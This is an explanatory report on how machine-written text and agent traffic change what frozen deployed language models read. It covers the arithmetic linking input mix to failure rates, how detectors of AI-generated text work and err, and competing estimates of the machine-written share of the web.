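# Machine-written text and AI agents in what deployed AI models read

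## What a deployed model reads and why the mix matters

A large language model is a program that continues a given text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. A frozen model is a deployed model whose weights stay fixed after release, but its inputs change. Language models now write a growing share of the web pages, documents and code that reach it, and some of its messages come from other AI systems. The model's input mix is the proportion of each kind of material and sender in a given period. Anyone who relies on tests of a frozen model needs to know whether a change in the mix changes the model's behaviour, because earlier test results may then no longer hold.

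### Frozen weights

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for Claude customers, says that each model name refers to one snapshot. The company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and it releases improved versions under new names. However, some older Claude models also have short aliases that point to the most recent snapshot, so a customer who uses an alias can get a different model without asking for it. The software around the weights can also change: the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them for safety, and the logic that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and says they are the most likely cause when a stable model seems to act differently.

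Leaving that software aside, a model with fixed weights is a fixed function. The same input gives the same probabilities for the next token, though not always the same answer, since most systems pick tokens partly at random. The probabilities differ from one use to the next only because the input does.

### What enters the context

A model's context is all the input it has when it generates text. In a plain chat, this is little more than standing instructions and the conversation so far. Deployed systems add much more. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists most of the sources: the businesses that build products on the model, their users, other people, other AI agents, documents, search results and tool outputs.

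| Channel | What arrives | How a machine can be behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User messages | Questions and instructions | A person pastes in a chatbot's draft, or a program takes the user's place |
| Retrieved pages | Pages that a search fetches and places in the context before the model answers | A language model wrote or edited the page |
| Uploaded documents | Reports, contracts, emails | The sender drafted them with a model |
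| Code | Files in a software project | A coding agent wrote them in an earlier session |
| Tool results | Output of a command, a database or a calculator | The tool passes on machine-written text |
| Messages from other agents | Offers, requests, reports on a subtask | An AI system wrote the message |

The channel through which text arrives does not determine who or what wrote it. Anthropic defines a user by role in the conversation, not by whether it is a person or an AI, so an AI counterpart, meaning another AI system that writes to the model where a person might have, can be an ordinary user. Similarly, a tool result may be a file that a person typed years ago, or a compiler's error message, which comes from software but not from a language model.

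The lower rows of the table matter most for agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task. After a person makes a request, the model calls a tool, the system adds the result to the context, and the model runs again, repeating this until it has a final answer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of the researchers' own day-to-day work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. An average session had 8.9 model calls that began with a user's message and 73.6 that began with a tool result. A few very long sessions raise those averages, but the medians, 1 and 15, also show more calls beginning with tool results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) records 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls in logs shared by open-source developers. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent also handed at least one task to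 a subagent, a second model instance that does part of the work and reports back.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) traces how one coding agent's context filled up over a single long session. At the first step, 99.7% of the tokens were system text, such as instructions and tool descriptions. Later, the accumulated history, mostly tool calls and their results, reached 84.3% of the tokens. At the last step, the model processed 166,721 tokens to write 151. The user's own words are a small part of such a context, so a test that varies only the user's prompt leaves most of it unchanged.

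### How a fixed model's average can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and the inputs it receives in use. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured it in about a million real queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Their similarity score, on which lower values mean a larger shift, averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places, so where users are can matter more than when they write. The paper also reports large performance losses. To measure these, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned small models on one batch of prompts and counted how often each did worse than an otherwise identical model trained on the newer or more local batch. The losses therefore show how much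 fresher training data would help, not whether a frozen model gets worse over time.

For machine-written text the basic arithmetic is short. Sort every input into two classes, human and machine. Let s be the machine share, f_H the model's failure rate on human inputs and f_M its failure rate on machine inputs, where "failure" is whatever the tester cares about, such as a wrong answer or an unsafe action. The overall failure rate F is

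F = (1 − s)·f_H + s·f_M

or, rearranged, F = f_H + s·(f_M − f_H). The second form makes it plain that the share acts only through the gap between the two rates.

In an invented case, a model fails on 2% of human inputs (f_H) and 3% of machine inputs (f_M). If machine inputs make up 10% of the total (s), the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 3% = 2.1%. If s rises to 40%, the rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 3% = 2.4%, which means 3,000 more failures per million inputs from the same model. If f_M were 10%, the same rise in s would take the rate from 2.8% to 5.2%. If f_M equalled f_H, the mix would not affect the rate, and if f_M were lower, more machine-written input would reduce it. Finding out which case applies requires measuring both failure rates.

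### Where the formula stops working

The formula is true by definition for any single period. Using it to forecast requires assuming that f_H and f_M stay constant, and there is reason to doubt that either will.

*Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, treats such text as a family of distributions, one for each combination of model, training, prompt and sampling settings. So when new models take over the writing, f_M can change even if s stays the same. In the invented case, a rise in f_M from 3% to 4% with s steady at 40% increases the total from 2.4% to 2.8%, more than the whole rise in s did.

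The same work assumes that human writing is fairly stable, at least over several semesters. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, noting that human text from before 2022 is increasingly out of date and that more recent text may not be human. A tester who wants a current value of f_H will therefore have trouble finding recent text that is known to be human, especially because detectors make errors.

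The formula treats each input as wholly human or wholly machine-written, but a model that answers from ten retrieved pages may be reading seven human ones and three machine-written ones. Suppose each page is machine-written with probability s, independently of the others. At s = 10%, about 65% of ten-page contexts contain at least one machine-written page; at 40%, over 99% do. If one such page is enough to cause a failure, failures are already widespread at 10% and have little room to increase. If it takes a majority, failures are very rare at 10% and much more common at 40%. The formula is linear in s, so it doesn't capture this difference, and a tester has to decide whether s is a share of pages, tokens or whole contexts.

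Part of s comes from the model's own output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes three techniques that feed this output back to the model. In compaction, the model summarizes a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. In note-taking, it writes to a file that it reads again later. Subagents return condensed reports, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, to the model that sent them out. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* counts 3,170 compactions in a day's 35,037 coding sessions, and 99% of them cut the context by more than 70%. Agents also wrote 55.3% of the committed lines in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, and a later session may read those files as input. A mistake in a summary can carry over into every step that follows, so failures cluster in ways that an average rate does not show. A model can also repeatedly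 retrieve its own published text from the web, which creates a slower feedback loop.

### Stock, flow and exposure

The "machine-written share", s, can mean at least three different numbers. The stock share is the machine-written proportion of all text that exists at a given date. The flow share is the machine-written proportion of text newly published in a given period. The exposure share is the machine-written proportion of the text a model retrieves or receives.

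A small hypothetical web has 900 old pages, all written by people. In one month 100 new pages appear, 50 of them written by language models. The flow share for the month is 50%, and the stock share is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. An agent researching recent events retrieves 20 pages, 16 of them new and 4 old. If half of those new pages are machine-written, the agent has read 8 machine-written pages out of 20, an exposure share of 40%. Another agent, researching medieval history, retrieves 20 old pages and has an exposure share of zero. If another 100 pages with the same split appear the next month, the flow share stays at 50% while the stock share rises to 100 out of 1,100, about 9%. Both trends can be true at once, so people who quote one against the other often don't disagree.

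The best-known figures describe stock or flow, but the formula uses the exposure share. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated text, including human text that a model edited. This is a stock share, and no fixed ratio converts it to an exposure share.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, showed that ranking can raise exposure to machine-written pages above their share of the pool or push it far below. They took 1,000 questions with ten real web pages each and added machine-written pages until these made up 67% of the pool. When the added pages were polished articles in the style of search-optimized sites, they made up about 80% of the top ten results. When the added pages were deliberately misleading, they made up 19% of the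 top ten with a standard keyword ranker and almost none with a ranker that used a language model.

The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed with the polished articles (68.2% before and 67.7% after, with the keyword ranker). In the formula, s rose from zero to about 80%, and the gap between f_M and f_H was close to zero. This result is limited evidence because Yu and colleagues had a model write the articles from the original pages, and the articles contained the right answer more often than the originals did.

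### Model collapse is a different problem

Much of the public worry about machine-written text concerns model collapse, the degradation of models that train on the output of earlier models. Yu and colleagues distinguish their subject from it. Collapse damages the new model's weights, so it affects every conversation, whatever the model reads there. Reading doesn't change a frozen model's weights, so if it gets last year's inputs again and the surrounding software is the same, it will behave as it did last year. Developers address collapse by choosing training data, while the operator of a frozen model can change what it retrieves, or the tests it has to pass, without changing the weights.

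### Two starting positions

A frozen model is a fixed function, so it is reasonable to hold that its test results remain valid over time. People who hold this view also have a good answer to the constant complaints that AI assistants are getting worse. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of unchanged models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, as that verdict became more common, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes, and individual voters grew harsher over time. The data contain no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues could rule out harder questions only through labels such as language and difficulty.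 Still, the rise most likely reflects a change in the voters rather than in the models.

The opposing view is that a test record covers only the inputs that somebody sampled. The usual justification for testing on held-out examples assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting recognition competition in which the training samples came from census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with under 1% error on the census workers' writing did much worse on the students'. The paper's experiments sort test questions by the date of the underlying material. On more recent material, two versions of GPT-5.6 scored lower at predicting scientific citations and higher at answering questions about the news. Across 19 open models and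 12 datasets, the older an evaluation was, the worse it predicted the next period's score. This is good evidence that a fixed model's score depends on when its inputs come from, but newer material differs in topics and vocabulary as well as in the amount of machine writing, and the paper does not separate these effects.

The two views are more compatible than they seem. A fixed function can keep the same failure rate on each kind of input while its average failure rate changes with the mix. If the old test included both kinds and recorded them separately, and the inputs within each kind still resemble the old ones, a tester can reweight the old rates to the new mix. But if people wrote every document in the test and were the only counterparts, the record contains no value for f_M, and reweighting cannot produce one.

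## Estimating shares with imperfect detectors

Web pages rarely carry a reliable label of who wrote them, so researchers estimate the machine-written share with detectors, which are programs that use a text's wording to predict whether it is machine-written. They choose a unit to count, decide whether edited text counts as machine-written, draw a sample, extract the main text, run one or more detectors, correct for the detectors' errors, and weight the sample to match the population. The choices made before running the detectors can also change the estimate a good deal, although detector errors get most of the attention.

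### Choosing what to count

Visokay and colleagues classify web pages, as does Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues judge each page by its longest paragraph and exclude pages where that paragraph has fewer than 100 words. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), by He and Govindan, classifies whole websites. If language models wrote 40 of a site's 100 pages, a page study counts 40 machine-written pages, while a site study may count one human-written site. When a frozen model retrieves pages, what enters its context is closer to a page than to a whole site.

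People often use models for editing, so estimates of the machine-written share depend on whether edited text counts. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify the user's own text. When a model has reworked every sentence of a human draft, the words can't be sorted into human-written and machine-written, so *EditLens* measures how much the model changed the original. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates this by multiplying scope (how much of the text the model edited) by intensity (how heavily it edited). A light edit of half the text (0.5 × 0.2) and a complete rewrite of a tenth of it (0.1 × 1) both score 0.1.

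Open Pangram, the free detector from the EditLens work, scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine-generated). Any yes-or-no count needs a cut-off on such a scale. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and higher scores as generated. Pew Research Center counts every page that scores 0.2 or more, so its figure includes most edited pages. Visokay and colleagues also include edited text, while He and Govindan try to leave out sites where a person wrote the text and a model only polished it.

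### Sampling and extraction

Most of these studies sample from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that publishes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Pew drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 snapshots. Such a sample is easy to analyse because every page has the same chance of selection, but it contains few pages from small groups such as the web's most central sites.

Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how well connected a domain is through links. From each snapshot they took all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier and a random sample of domains from the other tiers, then drew random pages within each domain. A page's chance of selection is its domain's chance times its own chance within the domain. If a study takes 1 domain in 10 and 1 page in 50 within each, that chance is 1 in 500, and each sampled page represents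 500 pages. When pages are collected without random sampling, their chances of selection are unknown. Even a careful sample of Common Crawl omits pages its crawler cannot reach, including those behind logins and on sites that block it.

The next step is to remove menus, footers and other repeated material, which would make a detector less accurate. Visokay, Dolezal and He and Govindan all use the extraction tool trafilatura for this. Visokay and colleagues then require at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words, and 58% of the archive's page captures pass. Their "share of web pages" is a share of that 58%, and it doesn't cover short posts and comments.

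### Two kinds of detector

Open Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Thai and colleagues started with human reviews, stories, news and web articles from before the release of large language models in 2022. For each text, they had a language model write a counterpart, called a "synthetic mirror". *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) introduced this method, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognizing topics. Thai and colleagues also had models edit the human texts, with instructions ranging from fixing mistakes to making the text more descriptive.

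Thai and colleagues labeled each edited text with its distance from the original, calculated from similarity in meaning or from overlapping phrases. Three human annotators who compared pairs of edited texts agreed moderately well with these measures. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model to predict the distance from the edited text alone, since a detector in use never has the original. Their best version distinguished human text from text with any AI involvement with 94% accuracy on their own test set. The web studies use a smaller version.

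Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, introduced, needs no machine-written training examples. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of L tokens, the log-perplexity is the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually appear:

log PPL = −(1/L) · Σᵢ log P₁(xᵢ)

Here P₁(xᵢ) is the probability that model 1 gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does "1, 2, 3, 4", whoever typed it. Conversely, a model that somebody asks for a story about a capybara astrophysicist will produce text that looks surprising to a detector without the prompt. Hans and colleagues therefore divide by the cross-perplexity, the average surprise of a second, similar model at the first model's predictions for every possible token v:

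log X-PPL = −(1/L) · Σᵢ Σᵥ P₁(v) · log P₂(v)

The Binoculars score is log PPL / log X-PPL, and a low score indicates machine writing. The denominator estimates how surprising any text on that subject would be. In the capybara case, the perplexity was above the average for both human and machine text. But the score was 0.73, under the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged the story as machine-written.

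### Where detectors fail

A detector's sensitivity is the proportion of machine-written texts that it flags. Its specificity is the proportion of human texts that it doesn't flag, and its false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Visokay and colleagues measured the two detectors' sensitivity on machine-written text from labelled test collections and their specificity on human text from pre-2022 web pages.

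| Text | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written, English | 72% | 73% |
| Co-written by a person and a model, English | 94% | 34% |
| Machine-written, other languages | 36% | 15% |
| Human, English, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Human, English, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Human, English mixed with another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

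Binoculars struggles with short text because its score is an average over tokens, which is noisier when there are few of them. On a dataset cited by He and Govindan, its miss rate rose from 4% at 256 tokens to 20% at 128. Open Pangram, by contrast, produces more false positives on long pages than on short ones. Its false positives also cluster within domains, which suggests that site templates trigger them.

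Both detectors miss most machine writing in languages other than English. Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company as Open Pangram, flagged 71% of these texts, so most of them are detectable. The test collection lacks several languages, including French, Spanish and Japanese, so the rates in the table may not hold for them.

Binoculars misclassifies much-copied passages as machine-written because models have memorized them, which makes them very predictable. In He and Govindan's study, their system flagged a site that hosts the Bible.

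The newest models cause the opposite error, in which detectors miss machine-written text. In 2025 He and Govindan could reliably identify sites they had made with the AI tools of Wix, a website builder. But their Binoculars-based system flagged none of the 67 sites they made after Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3. Pangram's commercial detector, however, correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a sample of new Wix posts and old human pages, so the newest text can still be detected, though not with the cheaper system. He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 sites costs about $300 with Binoculars and over $100,000 with the commercial detector.

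Researchers often run a second detector as a check, but two detectors can agree and both be wrong. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 500 articles that Pangram had called human and 500 that it had called AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the first group and 392 of the second. Without knowing who wrote the other 108, nobody can say which detector was wrong. Pew found 96% agreement between Open Pangram and a commercial Pangram model, but most pages in its sample were human-written, so the two would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, showed more modest agreement, at 0.61. Detectors from one company may also tend to miss the same texts, as Visokay and colleagues found with Open Pangram and Pangram 4.

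### Correcting the flagged share

If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share from the flagged share. Let p be the true machine-written share and q the share that the detector flags. Flags come from machine-written texts that it catches and human texts that it gets wrong:

q = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (1 − specificity) + p · (sensitivity + specificity − 1), and therefore

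p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a detector with 99% specificity and 80% sensitivity flags 10% of pages. Then p = (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.79, or 11.4%. Here the detector's misses outnumber its false positives, so the true share is higher than the flagged share.

The estimate depends heavily on the error rates. With the same 10% of pages flagged, a specificity of 95.5% instead of 99% lowers the estimate to 7.3%, while a sensitivity of 40% instead of 80% raises it to 23.1%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in q cause large errors in p. If they add up to exactly 1, the detector flags human and machine text equally often, so its output contains no information about the share.

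The correction fixes the estimated share but doesn't fix the labels on individual sites. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are machine-written, and the detector catches all of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 sites, it flags all 500 machine-written ones and 95 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so about one flag in six is wrong. The formula turns the flagged 5.95% back into 5%, but it can't identify which 95 flagged sites are human-written. This matters to anyone who wants to remove machine-written pages from a model's search results or sort old test inputs by author.

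### Learning error rates from old pages

Visokay and colleagues build the correction into a larger statistical model and use older web pages to measure specificity. Their sample has 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They treat flags on pages from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022 as almost entirely false positives, because machine-written text was rare on the web then.

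Open Pangram's English cut-off was set to give 1% false positives on human text from a test collection, but the rate on old English web pages was 4.5%. A study that assumed the 1% rate would have overstated the share of machine writing by several percentage points. Pangram 4, run on 20,100 of the old pages as a check, flagged two. Neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, which is good evidence that those 1,593 pages were false positives and not early machine writing.

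Sensitivity has to be measured on labelled collections because it can't be measured on old pages. When Visokay and colleagues measured Open Pangram's sensitivity, they left out the EditLens collection because the detector had been trained on part of it. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity on fully machine-written English text from about 73% to 90% and made the final estimate roughly a fifth too low.

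They then divide the pages into groups by language, length, PageRank tier and type of domain, such as .com or .gov. In each group, the model links the flagged share to the true share using the equation above. The model is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values, rather than one fixed value, for sensitivity, specificity and every other unknown. It then gives more weight to values that fit the data, and estimates the error rates and the true shares together. Uncertainty about an error rate widens the final interval. For groups with few pages, the estimates also draw on data from similar groups.

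The last step is to weight each group by its number of pages on the web. Suppose a sample has 1,000 pages from central sites and 1,000 from peripheral sites, with corrected machine-written shares of 10% and 30%. The plain average is 20%, but if peripheral sites hold 90% of all pages, the right answer is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. Weighting by PageRank instead of page counts would approximate what somebody who follows links at random comes across. This is a step towards an exposure share, though a model with a search tool doesn't follow links at random.

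The estimates are weakest after 2021, because nobody has a large set of web pages from that period known to be human-written. An increase in flags could therefore come from more machine writing or more false positives. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of about 24% for August 2026, with an interval from 22.9% to 24.4%, assumes that each detector's error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. With no shift, the estimate is 27.7%, but that version fits the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, they let specificity drift gradually. This fitted about as well as the single-shift version and gave between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The narrow interval is therefore valid only if the single-shift assumption is correct.

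In recent snapshots, Binoculars, the second detector, flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. It is close to uninformative in the fitted model, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram.

### Combining fifteen pages per site

He and Govindan reduce false positives before any correction by judging each site on many pages at once. Their system, DeGenTWeb, keeps only English pages with at least 200 tokens of main text, then removes those that are mostly lists or fragments and those that share more than half their content with other pages on the site. It computes a Binoculars score for each of 15 remaining pages and summarizes the scores by their 10th, 20th and so on up to 90th percentiles. A linear classifier with ten parameters uses these nine values to judge whether the site's prose is mostly machine-written.

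He and Govindan needed sites of known authorship to train and test the system. They took 10,000 human-written sites from a 2014 snapshot. To make machine-written sites, they had a language model briefly describe each page of 1,172 of the 2014 sites, then write new text from the description alone, keeping the page's layout. They also had models polish the text of 328 human-written sites to check that the system did not flag them as machine-written.

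With one page per site, the false-positive rate was 0.70% and the classifier missed 15.2% of machine-written sites. With 15 pages, the rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. These figures are cautious, since results were at least this good in 90% of 30 random splits of the data. With 15 pages but no filters, the rates were 1.7% and 13.7%. The system flagged at most three of the polished sites. In the example where 5% of sites are machine-written, a false-positive rate of 0.12% would make about one flag in 44 wrong, instead of one in six.

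Combining pages works because a detector's mistakes on different pages partly cancel out. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human pages independently, it would flag most of a site's 15 pages less than once in a million sites. The actual rate of 0.12% is far higher because mistakes cluster on sites such as online Bibles, where every page is a much-copied passage. The method fails on text from newer models for the same reason. If Binoculars misses nearly every page that a model writes, checking 15 pages is no better than checking one.

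He and Govindan sampled about 1.3 million sites from Common Crawl and could classify 117,069 of them, or 9%. Because of the strict filters, their shares apply only to English sites with plenty of prose.

### How a false trend arises

A steady error distorts the level of an estimate, but an error that changes over time can create a false trend or hide a real one.

A change in page length can raise the share of pages flagged even when the machine-written share stays the same. In an invented example, models write 20% of pages throughout. A detector catches 60% of the short machine-written pages and 90% of the long ones, with 1% false positives. If long pages go from 30% to 70% of the web, the flagged share rises from 14.6% to 17.0%. In the data that Visokay and colleagues use, pages of 300 words or more went from 49% to 54% of the total between 2019 and 2026. With the same invented rates, that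 adds only about 0.3 points, so longer pages cannot account for much of the rise they report. Their model lets specificity vary with length but holds sensitivity constant, so it removes only part of this effect.

New models can cause larger errors, even making a rising share appear to fall. Suppose the true share rises from 20% to 30%, while models that the detector always misses come to write half of the machine-written pages. The detector's sensitivity then falls from 80% to 40%. With 1% false positives, the flagged share drops from 16.8% to 12.7%. An analyst who corrects both figures using the old sensitivity of 80% estimates a true share of 20% at first and 14.8% later.

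DeGenTWeb's detector may have missed more text from newer models. The share of sites it finds to be machine-written rises steadily until the first half of 2025 and then dips. He and Govindan suspect that site owners had switched to newer models, and they call their figures lower bounds. The estimates by Visokay and colleagues could have the same problem, since their sensitivity figure for Open Pangram is based largely on text from models of around 2023. Their one-time shift can account for some of the difference, but not for sensitivity that keeps falling with each new release. To track that decline, a study would have to generate text with current models for every period and measure sensitivity again.

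## How much of the public web is machine-written

Recent estimates of the machine-written share of the public web range from 10% to about 50%, mostly because studies count different things. Some measure the share of all existing text, and others the share of newly published text. They also differ in whether they count pages, articles or whole sites, and in whether they include edited text. It is harder to reconcile the 10% and 32.8% that two studies reported for English pages in mid-2026, since both used the detector Open Pangram.

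### Shares of everything online

Visokay and colleagues give the broadest estimate, 23.6% for August 2026. It covers crawlable pages with at least 500 characters of main text, in every language, and includes pages that a model only edited. The share barely changed before February 2023. It then rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

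Both the estimated level and the recent acceleration depend on the assumption that the detectors' error rates shifted only once after 2021. In the pilot that allowed gradual drift instead, the model attributed the late rise in flags to false positives, and the estimated share fell towards the end of the series.

Pew Research Center found significant signs of machine writing on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. The 10% is the share of pages flagged, without correction for detector errors.

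Pew found that the share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This figure pools surviving pages from more than three and a half years, so it does not measure the share among pages published in 2026. It also describes an unusual group, because only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code. If 35% held for all the newer pages and the detector flagged 1% of the older ones, only about a quarter of English pages could be newer than ChatGPT. More likely, dated pages contain more machine writing than undated pages of the same age.

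### Shares of what is new

Dolezal and colleagues estimate that about 35% of newly published English websites were machine-written or machine-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled addresses that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 a month, and treated the date of the first saved copy as the publication date. They took at most one page from each host.

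Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) gives the highest figure, classifying 49.9% of articles from the first quarter of 2026 as "primarily AI-generated". An article generally counts as such when most of its text is machine-written or machine-assisted. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026, each with at least 100 words and with markup that identifies it to search engines as an article. It ran three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) and averaged the results. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025.

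Graphite has a commercial interest in this subject. It is a digital marketing agency, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, and its chief executive teaches search engine optimization. Graphite attributes the plateau to marketers finding that machine-written articles did badly in search. That explanation is convenient for an agency that competes with cheap automated content, though Graphite offers it only as a hypothesis.

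The plateau itself has better support, since all three detectors show a similar trend. It could be false if newer models evade detection, so Graphite tested the detectors on 6,000 articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. No detector missed more than 4.9% of any model's articles. Graphite did not test machine drafts that a person had rewritten.

A study by He, Govindan and colleagues classifies 20.9% of 2,839 English sites from the first seven months of 2026 as mostly machine-written. It dates each site by the earliest archived page in the sample, so this too is a share of new sites. The share was 25.0% in the first half of 2025, and the fall since then may only reflect the detector missing text from newer models. Across all the sites in the sample, going back to 2020, the share is 7.3%.

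These three studies therefore give quite different figures for early 2025: 25%, 35% and about 50%. He and colleagues' figure is the lowest partly because they try to exclude text that a model only polished, and count a site only if nearly all of it is machine-written. The other two figures probably differ largely because Dolezal and colleagues sample at most one page per site, while the other study samples articles. For example, He and colleagues found 18 sites that pay their advertising revenue to one account and hold over 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life. Those sites could add at most 18 pages to Dolezal and colleagues' sample, but any of the posts could enter a sample of articles.

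Counting new sites also misses changes in the writing on old sites. A study by He and colleagues examined 34,172 sites with several pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 4,774 of them, or 14%, the later pages scored clearly closer to machine writing than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates, an average of only 334 sites met the same test.

| Source | What it counts | Period | What qualifies | Share | Type |
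| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with 500+ characters of main text | August 2026 | Generated or edited | 23.6% | Stock, corrected for detector errors |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | August 2026 | Generated or edited | 32.8% | Stock, corrected |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 10% | Stock, uncorrected |
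| Pew Research Center | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 35% | Stock of newer pages, uncorrected |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one page each | Mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | About 35% | Flow, uncorrected |
| Graphite | New English articles | First quarter of 2026 | Mostly generated or assisted | 49.9% | Flow, average of three detectors |
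| He and colleagues | New English sites with plenty of prose | January to July 2026 | Site mostly generated | 20.9% | Flow, lower bound |

### A flat flow and a rising stock

Graphite's flat line and Visokay and colleagues' steep one look contradictory, but a constant flow share raises the stock share for as long as the flow share is the higher of the two. Let S be the stock share this year, f the flow share, and n the fraction of next year's pages that are new. If old pages disappear at the same rate whoever wrote them, next year's stock share is

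S′ = (1 − n)·S + n·f

so the change over the year is n·(f − S). Suppose that f stays at 50%, that a quarter of pages are new each year, and that S starts at 10%. The stock share then goes to 20%, 27.5% and 33.1% over three years, although nothing has changed in how new pages come about.

In this example the yearly gains shrink, from 10 points to 7.5 and then 5.6, because the stock share is approaching the flow share. The measured gains have instead grown. Among English-only pages, the stock share rose by 6.7 points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 10.8 points a year after that. With a flow share of 50%, gains of 10.8 points would require a large share of English pages, about two-fifths, to be new each year.

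So the two trends are compatible in direction, but a flat flow doesn't explain the acceleration. Graphite covers only articles, and the share may still be rising among product descriptions, company pages and other material. Pages may also be getting replaced faster, or owners may be rewriting old pages with a model, which changes the stock without adding a page. Some of the acceleration could also come from an increase in false positives, as in the pilot.

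### Why 10% and 32.8% differ

The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% for English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' data is hard to explain. Both studies sampled Common Crawl and ran Open Pangram. The samples are a month apart, a difference of about one percentage point at the recent rate of growth. Visokay and colleagues also ran Binoculars on English pages, but it has little weight in their estimate.

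The largest documented difference is in which pages count. Visokay and colleagues' 500-character minimum leaves only 58% of captures across all languages. If English pages pass at the same rate and the excluded pages contain no machine writing, 32.8% of the pages they keep is 19% of all English pages. They estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it.

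The definition of an English page may also matter. Visokay and colleagues put pages with English and another language in a separate bilingual group, where the machine-written share is 20.2%. Combining these with the English-only pages lowers the share from 32.8% to 27.6%, or about 16% of all captures by the same arithmetic. This adjustment applies only if Pew's sample includes bilingual pages.

Correcting for detector errors raises Pew's estimate only from 10% to 12.7%. Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Open Pangram catches about 72% of fully machine-written English text in a standard test collection. With those two rates, the correction from the previous section gives (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) ≈ 0.127. For correction alone to raise 10% to 32.8%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of machine-written pages.

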